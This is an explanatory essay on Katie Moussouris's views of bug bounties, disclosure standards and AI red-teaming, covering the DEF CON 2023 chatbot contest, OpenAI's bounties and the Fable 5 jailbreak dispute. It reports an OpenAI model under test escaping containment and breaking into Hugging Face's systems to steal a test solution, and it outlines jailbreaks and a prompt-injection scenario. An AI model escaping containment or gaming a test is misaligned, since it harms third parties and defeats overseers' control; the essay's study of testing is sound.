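# Katie Moussouris on AI red-teaming and what counts as a security test

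## Who Katie Moussouris is and how security flaws are normally handled

Katie Moussouris is a computer security specialist. She created Microsoft's first bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, led the launch of the first such programme in the US government, and co-wrote the two international standards on receiving and handling those reports. She now runs a consultancy, Luta Security. She is sceptical of AI "red-teaming", in which people try to make an AI model misbehave. The best-known such public event took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, where more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. Moussouris doubts that such events, or AI companies' voluntary promises about testing, amount to rigorous security testing.

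Moussouris asks three things of a security test. The people running it should set out in advance which systems, methods and kinds of flaw it covers. They should agree with the testers on what counts as a flaw, so that both can recognise a valid report. And the organisation should have a working process for fixing the flaws testers find and their underlying causes. She formed these views on ordinary software, and much of her public record concerns bug bounties and has nothing to do with AI. Some applications of these views to chatbots are her own, and others are inferred from her position.

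### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to break its security. Practitioners often just say "bug", although plenty of bugs have no security consequences. The British edition of the disclosure standard, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 29147:2018* (2018), formally defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy". A flaw is therefore a vulnerability only relative to some rule about what the system should allow. For a bank's website, the rule is often too obvious to write down (one customer must not read another's statements), which is presumably why the definition includes implicit policies.

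Organisations learn about their vulnerabilities in several ways, and the terms for these are easy to confuse.

| Activity | Who tests | On what terms | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure | Anyone who comes across a flaw | No contract and usually no payment; the organisation publishes a contact point and some ground rules | The finder tells the party that can fix the flaw and, in time, those at risk learn of it |
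| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the rules, or an invited group | A published scope; payment for valid reports only, usually to the first person to report each flaw | The organisation, or a platform it hires, sorts the reports and pays; the organisation has to do the fixing |
| Penetration test | Hired professionals | A contract covering an agreed set of systems; payment for the work itself | The testers report to the client, who decides what to fix |
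| Red-teaming, in the security sense | Staff or contractors imitating a real adversary | An agreed objective, often without warning to most of the defenders | The organisation learns how far the attackers got and whether anyone noticed |

Disclosure programmes, bug bounties and penetration tests overlap in practice. In Wittes, Moussouris and Patja's *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (2024), an interview for the Lawfare podcast, Moussouris describes disclosure programmes as bounties "without the cash". In ReversingLabs' interview *The Future of Bug Bounties* (2023), she calls private, invitation-only bounties a type of penetration test. Triage means deciding whether a report is valid, new and serious, and who must act on it. Remediation means fixing the flaw, checking the fix and correcting the process behind the flaw. Bounty platforms typically require the finder to stay silent until the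 organisation has fixed the flaw, as Moussouris said in the Lawfare interview, whereas someone who reports a flaw directly can warn the public after a reasonable wait.

"Red-teaming" has drifted furthest from its original meaning. In security, a red team tests an organisation's people, alarms and procedures as much as its software. In AI, the word covers almost any attempt to get a bad output from a model. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), objects that people apply the term to all kinds of AI testing, often misleadingly, when red-teaming should be one phase of a broader process. CSET returned to DEF CON a year later, and its *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported that the term had become somewhat clearer but that questions remained about how to do the work.

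### Her career

Moussouris told ReversingLabs that she learned to hack on a local bulletin board system, alongside members of the Boston hacker group L0pht, then studied molecular biology and mathematics and worked on the Human Genome Project. She then moved to systems administration, where attackers broke into the networks she ran and she had to patch them herself. In the early 2000s she became a penetration tester at @stake, a company that grew out of L0pht and sold professional hacking to banks, other companies and a few governments. She told Wittes and colleagues that "we got wrong" the assumption that clients who paid to hear about their flaws would fix them.

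She joined Microsoft in 2007 and spent about seven years there, creating programmes for working with outside hackers rather than writing product code. By October 2012 she led the company's security community and strategy team, a post she listed beside her hacker handle on a Microsoft security blog (Moussouris, 2012, *BlueHat*). Her first large programme, Microsoft Vulnerability Research, had the company look for flaws in other firms' software, on the argument that damage to the Windows ecosystem was damage to the internet as a whole. Microsoft was not used to finding and reporting flaws in this way. Its existing policy was little more than a promise to thank people who reported flaws quietly and gave it time to produce a fix. Moussouris wrote the company's first formal disclosure policy, which applied whether Microsoft found a flaw, received a report of one or coordinated between several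 affected firms.

After Microsoft, she spent two years as chief policy officer of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, according to Yang in *On the Wire Podcast*. She founded Luta Security in 2016. She also helped the State Department renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, according to her official witness biography from U.S. Congress (2021). She later served a two-year term on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigates major security incidents somewhat as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. She recused herself from the board's highly critical report on Microsoft, as did the company's competitors and partners.

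Her authority on vulnerability handling is therefore hard to dispute, but she also has a commercial interest in the subject. Luta Security creates and manages bounty and disclosure programmes, and her profile on the company's site, Luta Security's *Katie Moussouris*, invites organisations that want one to contact her. Her third demand, a working process for fixing flaws, is close to what the company sells. She told Wittes and colleagues that when a start-up asks for a bounty, Luta first assesses its security maturity, and the start-up usually learns that it is not ready. Luta is probably both talking clients out of a product they do not need and steering them towards preparatory work of the kind it provides. In her favour, the first editions of the two standards date from 2013 and 2014, before she had a company to promote.

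### The first Microsoft bounty

The design of Microsoft's first bounty best shows how Moussouris thinks about paying for flaws. The browser company Netscape had already offered $500 a bug in 1995, and Google began paying $1,337 for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010. But Microsoft's executives had vowed never to pay, because outsiders were already sending the company at least 250,000 non-spam messages a year about possible flaws for free.

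Moussouris spent three years changing their minds, as she describes in Luta Security's *Celebrating 10 Years of Microsoft's Bug Bounties* (2023). Her first argument was about cost. She calculated that at $5,000 a bug, Microsoft could cover Windows, Office and Internet Explorer, going three versions back on each, for less than $1.9 million, which was less than the cost of creating and testing one emergency patch. The argument failed because Microsoft could already get bug reports for free. She succeeded with an argument about deadlines. Some researchers sold their findings to brokers such as the Zero Day Initiative, which passed them to Microsoft free of charge but published the details after 120 days. Microsoft's leadership agreed to pay for direct reports if Moussouris could show that more bugs were arriving through brokers than from researchers themselves. She needed two years of data to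 prove a trend, and eventually had it for Internet Explorer.

She had also noticed that researchers who found flaws in a beta, or trial version, of Internet Explorer waited to report them until the finished version came out. Researchers who reported flaws for free wanted public credit, which came as a mention in a Microsoft security bulletin. Microsoft issued no bulletin for a flaw that affected only a beta. Reports therefore spiked just after customers had finished their own testing and installed the product.

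The bounty that opened on 26 June 2013 paid for flaws in the beta of Internet Explorer 11, from the start of the beta period. Most of the people it was aimed at were going to report to Microsoft anyway, so it did not need to outbid criminals or intelligence agencies. The money only had to persuade people to report sooner, while a fix was cheap and few customers were exposed. In the first thirty days Microsoft received eighteen reports of medium to high severity for a total of less than $28,000, or under $1,560 each. Four described sandbox escapes, which are ways of breaking out of the confined space where a browser runs untrusted code. Luta Security adds that the bounty reversed the drift towards brokers. These figures come from the person who designed the programme, using Microsoft's internal data, so they are good evidence of what she intended but somewhat weaker evidence of how much the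 bounty changed.

A companion programme offered up to $100,000 for a new exploitation technique, a reusable method of getting past a system's built-in defences. Moussouris had again considered competing buyers. An attacker whose technique still works can use it with each newly discovered flaw, so has little reason to buy another. Microsoft had a strong reason to pay, since defeating one technique blocks many attacks. The researcher James Forshaw received the first full award.

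In O'Reilly's *Katie Moussouris on procuring and processing bug reports*, she calls a bounty a "focus incentive" and tells organisations to decide what types of bug report they want before they offer money. That advice already includes two of her three demands, a defined scope and a decision about which flaws are worth reporting. The third, the ability to sort and fix what comes in, was easier to overlook at Microsoft because the company had long had it. Microsoft's programme started narrow and has since grown considerably. In December 2025 Microsoft (2025) brought all its online services into scope by default, including new ones from the day of release, after awarding more than $17 million over the previous year. Even this very wide scope is written down and comes with rules of engagement.

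The Microsoft bounty led directly to the Pentagon's. Michael Sulmeyer, then a Defense Department official, heard Moussouris lecture on the economics behind it and asked her to brief his colleagues. Hack the Pentagon ran in 2016 as a result. By her account to O'Reilly, participants reported 138 vulnerabilities in 21 days, and the department paid $75,000 in bounties and fixed all of them within about six weeks. Its usual security contractors cost more than $1 million a year and typically produced two or three reports a month. That comparison understates the bounty's cost, since the $75,000 excludes the staff who handled the reports. A contributor to *Drive It Like You Stole It*, Decipher's oral history of the programme, recalled that the Pentagon had run "all sorts of pen tests and red teams" beforehand to avoid embarrassment, and had believed its defences were pretty good.

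### What the two standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish both of the standards that Moussouris co-wrote. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, which is how a vendor receives outside reports of possible flaws and tells users about the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling, which is the vendor's internal work between those two steps.

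ISO (2018) presents 29147 as a set of requirements and recommendations for vendors who choose to practise disclosure. A vendor must have a public disclosure policy, and the contents list in the BSI edition shows that the only element the policy must contain is a preferred way to make contact. A statement of scope is recommended, along with elements such as secure communication and recognition for the finder, and a timeline for disclosure is optional. Moussouris is therefore stricter about scope for a security test than her own standard is for a disclosure policy. The difference makes sense, because a vendor with a standing channel can accept any report, and would be foolish to refuse news of a serious flaw because it fell outside a list. In a test or a contest, people go looking for flaws, and without a scope nobody can say afterwards what they covered.

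ISO (2019) describes 30111 as guidance on how to process and remediate reported vulnerabilities, for use together with 29147. The Slovenian edition, SIST (2020), sets out the detail. A vendor "shall" develop and maintain an internal handling policy, and in ISO's vocabulary "shall" marks a binding requirement while "should" marks a recommendation. The policy should name the departments responsible, guard against leaks before a fix exists and set a target schedule for producing one. Senior managers should make sure that the work has the resources it needs. The process itself runs through six phases:

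1. preparation, in which the vendor sets up the policy and the people;
2. receipt of the report;
3. verification that the flaw is real;
4. development of a remedy;
5. release of the remedy;
6. post-release work.

Under 30111, handling a flaw includes identifying its root cause as well as patching it, so that developers can avoid repeating the mistake in later products. This part of the standard is closest to Moussouris's third demand.

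Following either standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and Luta Security says legislators around the world have written the standards into law. ISO confirmed 29147 in 2024 but now lists it for revision. A working group has drafted a third edition of 30111. ISO describes the draft as applicable to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities, whereas the current edition addresses vendors.

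## What the 2023 DEF CON contest and the White House commitments could show

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that seven companies had promised to have their most advanced AI models red-teamed. Three weeks later, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots at DEF CON while government officials looked on. Moussouris does not seem to have commented publicly on the promises or the contest, so her views on them can only be inferred from what she has said about ordinary software and, more recently, about AI companies' own tests.

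### The contest

The Generative Red Team contest (GRT) grew out of a demonstration at DEF CON in 2022. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser of the conference's AI section recalls setting up two image generators and showing visitors how to break them. One method was to ask for a picture at a higher resolution than the model had learned to produce. Each pixel depended on the prompt and a limited square of the surrounding image. That square was sized for the training pictures, so larger pictures went wrong. The demonstration taught people how the models worked, but it had little to do with security.

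The 2023 contest was far larger, with about 2,200 people sending nearly 165,000 messages over two and a half days. AI Village ran it with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others supplied the models, and Scale AI built the platform. Each contestant had a laptop and 50 minutes to attempt any of 20 challenges on eight chatbots, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023). DailyAI reported that the contestants did not know which company's model they were attacking. Contestants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, graders awarded points, and a leaderboard showed the scores.

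The challenges covered different kinds of failure. Ben Bowman got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret by telling it that his name was the number on file, then asking what his name was. Kennedy Mays persuaded another chatbot that 9 + 10 = 21, first as an "inside joke" and then without qualification. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* lists other results, including discrimination against a job candidate based on caste and a reference to a 28th amendment to the US Constitution, which has 27. Only Bowman's result looks like a conventional security flaw, because an outsider extracted information that the system had been told to protect.

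The number of messages is a poor measure of how much the contest found. A single success could take dozens of messages, and many contestants presumably found the same weaknesses. Moussouris discounted a similarly large count in 2026, when TechFinitive asked her about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software with AI, for *Don't panic, says Katie Moussouris*. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 possible flaws in open-source code. She estimated that perhaps 1,500 were valid, some of them duplicates or too minor to fix, and thought about 90 patches existed. She would probably want the same breakdown for the DEF CON contest.

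In May 2023, *AI Hacking Village at DEF CON This Year* (Schneier, 2023) relayed the announced plan to disclose any bugs through "industry-standard responsible disclosure practices". The organisers then planned to give the prompts and outputs to researchers in September 2023 and to publish a dataset in August 2024. DailyAI expected public findings in about February 2024, roughly six months after the contest. That is longer than the 120 days that bug brokers used to give Microsoft, but the public timetable does not show how soon the companies could begin repairs.

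### Whether it was a security test

The contest could not certify that any chatbot was secure. The sceptical argument for this is that a security test needs a defined target, an adversary to imitate and a pass mark, and the contest lacked some of these. Two of those three requirements are too strict. Moussouris has not made this argument, and only the defined target is clearly among her own demands.

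The organisers knew which eight models they were testing but hid the names from contestants, which was probably sensible because it discouraged people from concentrating on the most famous company. But contestants also lacked a description of what each model should and should not do. Some challenges implied one, as with the card number. When a chatbot goes along with bad arithmetic, though, it is hard to say without a specification whether it is malfunctioning or humouring the user.

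A chatbot in a contest also differs from the product a customer uses. A security tester at a real company who saw Bowman's result would ask why the chatbot could read the card number at all. The safest fix might be to keep the number in a separate database and never show it to the model. A contest that tests only the conversation cannot show whether a company has done this.

Moussouris has criticised a test of ordinary software on similar grounds. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. She told Wittes and colleagues that CrowdStrike had checked the update file with a validator but had never tested it by running it. She objected that the company had not tested what its customers would experience. She would presumably also want AI companies to test the whole product, including its filters and its connections to other software.

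Coverage was also thin for such a large crowd. The 165,000 messages averaged 75 per contestant and about 1,000 for each combination of the eight chatbots and 20 challenges. That is enough to expose easy failures. But contestants were competing for points, so they had reason to focus on whatever seemed likely to work, and few had time to develop a difficult attack. Cody Ho, a Stanford computer science student, achieved two of the four winning scores after entering five times. His entries gave him just over four hours of attempts, while a real attacker can take weeks. So if nobody broke a particular model on a particular challenge, that was weak evidence of safety.

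The requirement for an adversary comes from security red-teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes security red teams as starting from a realistic account of who might attack and how, then imitating that attacker to find the most dangerous flaws. The DEF CON contestants were not asked to do this. Carlos Moreno, a contestant CyberScoop interviewed, imitated a student instead. He explored how students in Oklahoma might use chatbots to navigate conflicts over the teaching of history, which is a reasonable thing to investigate.

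Still, plenty of useful security work does not imitate anyone in particular. A penetration tester can look for any exploitable flaw in the agreed systems, and a bug bounty hunter usually does. AI products can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's AI red team accounts for this by identifying whom it is imitating in each test, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user. Moreno's experiment would qualify under this approach if someone had decided beforehand that students were the users to worry about. Testing whether an AI product resists attack requires an adversary, but many other claims about the product can be tested without one.

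The pass mark is the weakest of the three requirements. The contest had a criterion for each challenge, but no rule for how many successful attacks would make a model fail overall. Ordinary security tests seldom have such a rule either. A penetration test normally ends in a list of flaws for the client. Moussouris told Wittes and colleagues that in security "nobody is measuring best outcomes", and that nobody knows how many incidents or bugs of a given type a well-run organisation should have. She regards this as a failing of her own field. A critic who rejects the DEF CON contest for lacking a pass mark would also have to reject most penetration tests and bounties, including Hack the Pentagon, whose 138 reports did not certify the department's systems as secure.

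Searching for flaws can show that they exist, but almost never that none remain. The contest showed that a person with no special access could make a chatbot reveal a secret within 50 minutes. Unlike a good bounty, it had no prior statement of correct behaviour against which to judge the other results. This criticism is close to Moussouris's demand for agreement on what a flaw is, and it seems to me the strongest objection to the contest as a security test.

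The name of the event made the confusion worse. CSET reports that some experts consider prompt hacking closer to stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits, than to security red-teaming. It adds that using the term only for prompt hacking leaves out AI systems that do not take instructions in ordinary language, and favours safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defending a system against malicious actors). Some of the contest's organisers acknowledged that they had used the term ambiguously. A security professional who hears "red-teaming" will assume that somebody also tested the companies' staff and alarms, which nobody at DEF CON did.

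### What the organisers wanted and what they changed

The organisers could reply that they never set out to certify anything. Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury wrote in the abstract of their conference talk, *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, that they had built the event to enlarge the community able to evaluate language models. They considered this work "much more than prompt injections and jailbreaks", which are ways of slipping instructions past a model's safeguards. They also expected observers from the White House, the EU and two US science agencies to come and learn from the hackers. In CSET's *How I won DEF CON's generative AI red teaming challenge*, one of the winners also described an ambition to go beyond one-off jailbreaks.

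The contest did well as training. It let about 2,200 people test models that many of them had never tried to break, and the variety of challenges was an advantage. Public exercises can also address questions that a security test cannot, such as whether an answer is biased or harmful. People disagree about this, and *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) devotes a chapter to power, uncertainty and dissensus. A public exercise can record the disagreement, but a security test needs rules that settle it before anyone starts.

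Some of the contest's backers made larger claims. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* said in its headline that thousands of people would "vet security" at DEF CON. According to ExecutiveGov, Alan Mislove of the White House science office later cited the event in support of external red-teaming, which he considered effective at detecting bias, discrimination and privacy risks. Mislove's claim is easier to defend than NVIDIA's, because detecting a risk requires only some examples of it. Moussouris's scepticism would apply mostly to NVIDIA's headline, though this is an inference.

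The second contest, GRT 2, took place at DEF CON in August 2024 and was designed quite differently. About 500 people compared the behaviour of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with its published documentation. Participants had to show that the documentation was wrong or incomplete about what the model could do or what hazards it posed. A panel from the developer's side judged the reports and paid cash for those that succeeded. Like a bug bounty, the contest had a single named target, a written standard, and a vendor who had to respond. These features largely meet Moussouris's first two demands, although there is no sign that she influenced the change.

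The organisers were still dissatisfied. In February 2025, DEF CON and the University of Chicago published the first Hackers' Almanack, a report on the conference's findings. According to Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025), it warned that AI systems remained far too easy to break into and that security practices needed a fundamental overhaul. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, the Almanack said that public red-teaming of an AI model "is not possible" because the documentation of what models should do is fragmented and the evaluations in it are inadequate.

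This criticism carries particular weight because it came from the conference that hosted both contests. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, by someone who ran both, similarly argues that the focus on AI red-teaming is "missing the forest for the trees". The writer points out that people come to trust conventional software through disclosure programmes and CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known flaws. Moussouris has spent much of her career working on these systems.

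"Not possible" is still too strong. Developers can correct poor documentation, and GRT 2 showed that people can test a model against the documentation it has. The Almanack's own remedies rest on the same assumption. *Rethinking AI Red Teaming and the Future of AI Security*, a summary by andreasiposova, says they start with defining what an AI system should and should not do, and then include building security into the design and using red-teaming as one part of wider testing. The summary also includes a harder objection, that red-teaming mostly finds known types of flaw and misses the ones nobody has thought of. Better documentation would help less with those.

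### The White House commitments

The companies' promises of July 2023 were just as vague about what "red-teaming" meant. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* reproduces the text, in which the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" and listed misuse, harm to society and national security among the topics to cover. The text does not specify who the external testers should be, how much access or time they should get, or what result should delay a release. A company could claim to have kept its word whether it hired specialists for six months or invited a few academics for an afternoon.

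The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then released. On a strict reading, they did not oblige a company to test any chatbot it was already selling. There was some logic to this, since the most worrying new capabilities would appear in new models.

No regulator enforced the commitments, and the text set no penalty for breaking them. A company that ignored its promise risked embarrassment and possibly a complaint that it had deceived consumers. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, but such a call does not give an auditor the power to stop a release. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. White House officials presented them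 as a "bridge to regulation", a phrase quoted in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

The promises had some value. Most of the companies already ran internal red-teaming exercises, but KTVZ noted that they had never before all committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release. Journalists and legislators can also hold a company to a public promise. Such a promise is evidence of what the company intends, but very little evidence of how secure its models are.

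The companies also agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Google (2023) extended its bounty programme to AI that October, published criteria for what it would reward, and linked the change to the commitments. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* later said that researchers often had no way to report a jailbreak to its developer, and that most of the available channels required overly broad non-disclosure agreements. Moussouris had objected to such an agreement in OpenAI's bounty, telling Culafi that it was "shortsighted". These agreements weaken the commitment if they stop researchers from disclosing flaws that the company decides not to fix.

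Her remarks on software in general suggest that she would not expect voluntary promises to be enough. In Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, she complains that companies fix faults the public can see and put off the others, and argues that governments will have to make software companies legally liable, much as they came to require seatbelts in cars. But she told Wittes and colleagues that blanket liability could stifle innovation and favour established firms. She wanted companies to be held responsible for negligence, along with the investors who press them to gain users before hiring a security team. She was not discussing the White House commitments, but they had the weakness she describes, since companies faced few consequences if they neglected the work.

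In July 2026, Moussouris made her most direct comments on how AI companies test their models, after an OpenAI security evaluation went badly wrong. The unreleased model being tested found a previously unknown flaw in its supposedly controlled environment, moved to another machine with internet access, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the solution to the test. In *OpenFace*, Moussouris wrote that OpenAI owned up only after several days and a public disclosure by Hugging Face.

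The accident complicates the usual idea of scope. A human penetration tester's contract gives them good reason to stay within scope, but an AI agent under test may treat the boundary as one more obstacle. Moussouris therefore asks for containment that matches the model's capability, and for monitoring good enough that the laboratory notices an escape before the victim does. She overstates the case when she writes that "none of that exists today". OpenAI had a containment environment, and the model had to find a flaw to get out of it, though the containment was still inadequate for that model.

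She also wants laboratories to be required to notify anyone affected when something escapes. This goes further than both the 2023 White House commitments and her own disclosure standard, which is normally voluntary. She does not specify how quickly laboratories would have to do this or who would check that they had.

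## What counts as a flaw in an AI model

A memory error is about as clear a flaw as software can have. If a program writes data past the end of its allotted space, an attacker may be able to use the overflow to run their own code. Nobody wants the program to do this, and an engineer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and run the same input again to check that the problem is gone. Moussouris's demands for a written scope and an agreed idea of what counts as a flaw are fairly easy to meet for errors like this.

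An unwanted answer from a chatbot is much harder to classify. The same explanation of how malware hides from antivirus software can help a security student or a criminal. Anthropic acknowledges this problem when it explains which requests its Fable 5 model should refuse. Legitimate penetration testing differs from a real attack mainly in who does it and what authorisation they have, and a model usually cannot check either.

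Whether a behavior counts as a flaw also depends on the developer's policy. Anthropic publishes its models' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything, so it does not try to stop people from getting the models to reveal them. The same disclosure would be a leak at a company that keeps its system prompts secret.

A company can define the scope of a website test by listing addresses and forbidden methods. Listing systems does little to narrow a chatbot test, because a chatbot produces poems, tax advice and malware through the same text box. The organisers have to list the kinds of answer they care about instead, which already involves deciding what counts as a flaw. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so the organisers must decide how often a bad answer has to appear before it counts.

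### Security flaws, safety failures and capabilities

People report three things as flaws in AI models. One is a security flaw, which lets someone do what the system's owner or user has not allowed. For example, hidden text on a web page could cause a visitor's AI agent to email private files to a stranger. The stranger would then have data they had no right to, much as if they had broken into the visitor's computer.

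A safety failure can happen without a break-in. If a chatbot gives a user workable instructions for a biological weapon, nobody has exceeded their access rights, but the instructions endanger other people.

An intended capability is something the developer built the model to do, such as fixing bugs in code. It may also help attackers, but removing it would take it away from everyone else too.

The word "jailbreak" blurs these distinctions because it describes a technique regardless of the result. A jailbreak may produce weapon instructions or programming help that the developer had blocked only as a precaution.

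### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the company ruled the content of model answers "strictly out of scope" unless it had a further, directly verifiable security impact on a covered service. A report that ChatGPT would write malicious code therefore earned nothing, while a report of a prompt that exposed another customer's data could presumably earn a reward. OpenAI said it excluded model safety problems because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

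The exclusion was defensible. A company that pays only the first finder has to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. Thousands of differently worded jailbreaks may exploit a single weakness in a model's training or a dozen separate ones, and it is hard to tell which. The company also has no faulty line of code to correct, and training a model to resist one jailbreak may leave close variants working. But the exclusion gave people less reason to look for safety failures, since a form without a reward attracts less effort than a bounty.

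In her comments to TechTarget, Moussouris objected to the rule that forbade researchers to publicly disclose the vulnerabilities they submitted, but she did not criticise the exclusion of jailbreaks. She said the disclosure rule did not "serve the public greater good, nor does it serve OpenAI". She argued that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when the pay is not guaranteed, and that the public should hear about any issue OpenAI chose not to fix, since it could still pose a significant risk. These objections would apply equally to a bounty for ordinary software. She may well have approved of excluding jailbreaks, given her advice to decide first which reports to pay for.

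Three years later, on 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers agents, AI products that take actions on a user's behalf. OpenAI will pay if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, as long as the attack works at least half the time. This looks like a security flaw, though OpenAI files it under safety. If users can reach data or features beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants the report to go to the original security bounty. Its two teams can pass reports to each other.

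OpenAI's public programme still excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular harms, such as answers that could help someone make a biological weapon, and researchers can apply to join. It may also reward an unlisted flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI has therefore kept much of its 2023 reasoning and still prefers problems it can fix one at a time. But researchers can now earn a reward for showing harm without showing a breach of security, and they know in advance roughly what counts, which was often not the case at the 2023 DEF CON contest.

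### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger guardrails, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse certain requests. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

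The government acted after learning of a private report by researchers whom the press, and later Anthropic, identified as Amazon's. The researchers had got Fable 5, despite its guardrails, to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials had a reasonable case for concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had repeatedly said its Mythos-class models had hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Only the guardrails made Fable 5 suitable for the public, so a way past them was worrying even if the first results were modest. Tom's Hardware reported the administration's account from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the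 problem or withdraw the model. Sacks added that the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. An official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen.

Anthropic's side disputed much of this. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited an Anthropic source who said that the government had called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. But it argued that a narrow jailbreak was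 no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said it had warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. That warning was honest, but it also supports the official's complaint that Anthropic knowingly took the risk.

The researchers seem to have acted properly. Fortune reported that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, which is the normal first step in vulnerability disclosure. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding with officials, though Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked for the tests. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to GeekWire, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The researchers also got help that Fable 5's guardrails were supposed to block, which was worth reporting however the government responded.

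### Moussouris's reading of the report

Anthropic shared the report with Moussouris privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass". Programmers need to be able to ask a model to repair bugs, explain why the repairs matter and write tests to confirm they work. She considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and says Anthropic could not meaningfully "fix" it. She told The Atlantic that Fable 5 was "working as intended" (quoted in Willison 2026). She also said Anthropic was not paying her.

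She described scripts for testing patches, whereas Anthropic described a demonstration of an exploit. These may well be the same thing, because a common way to test a patch is to attack the software before and after applying it. Security professionals call a harmless demonstration of an attack a proof of concept. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable 5's ability to create proofs of concept appeared to have alarmed the White House.

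Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the vulnerabilities before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in other people's software. Moussouris is probably right that a good coding model has to be able to find and repair vulnerabilities. She is less convincing when she says that nobody bypassed a guardrail. Anthropic had good reason to adopt her wording, yet it called the technique a bypass and the behaviour a "borderline case".

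Anthropic says it sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made the margin unusually large for Fable 5. A jailbreak can therefore get past the filters without reaching anything the company considers dangerous. The researchers judged Fable 5 by what its filters were supposed to block, while Moussouris judged it by what a model ought to do for defenders. Each was right by their own standard. Disputes over ordinary software seldom involve such different standards.

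Moussouris went further in July, writing in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the danger comes from bugs and not from models' capabilities. This is too simple, because organisations often take weeks or months to install patches, and a tool that finds flaws faster than they can patch them gives attackers an advantage in the meantime. But she also wrote that "not all guardrails need to go", so her disagreement with Anthropic is largely about which guardrails to keep.

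Moussouris's reading of the report is difficult to check. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, and that colleagues who signed an open letter against the controls had not. The signatories, about 100 according to Kahn, had good reasons to think that other models could do similar work, but they could not confirm her account of what the researchers had done.

Anthropic's later tests supported her assessment of severity. The company found that eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reported that, "by all accounts", the capabilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge.

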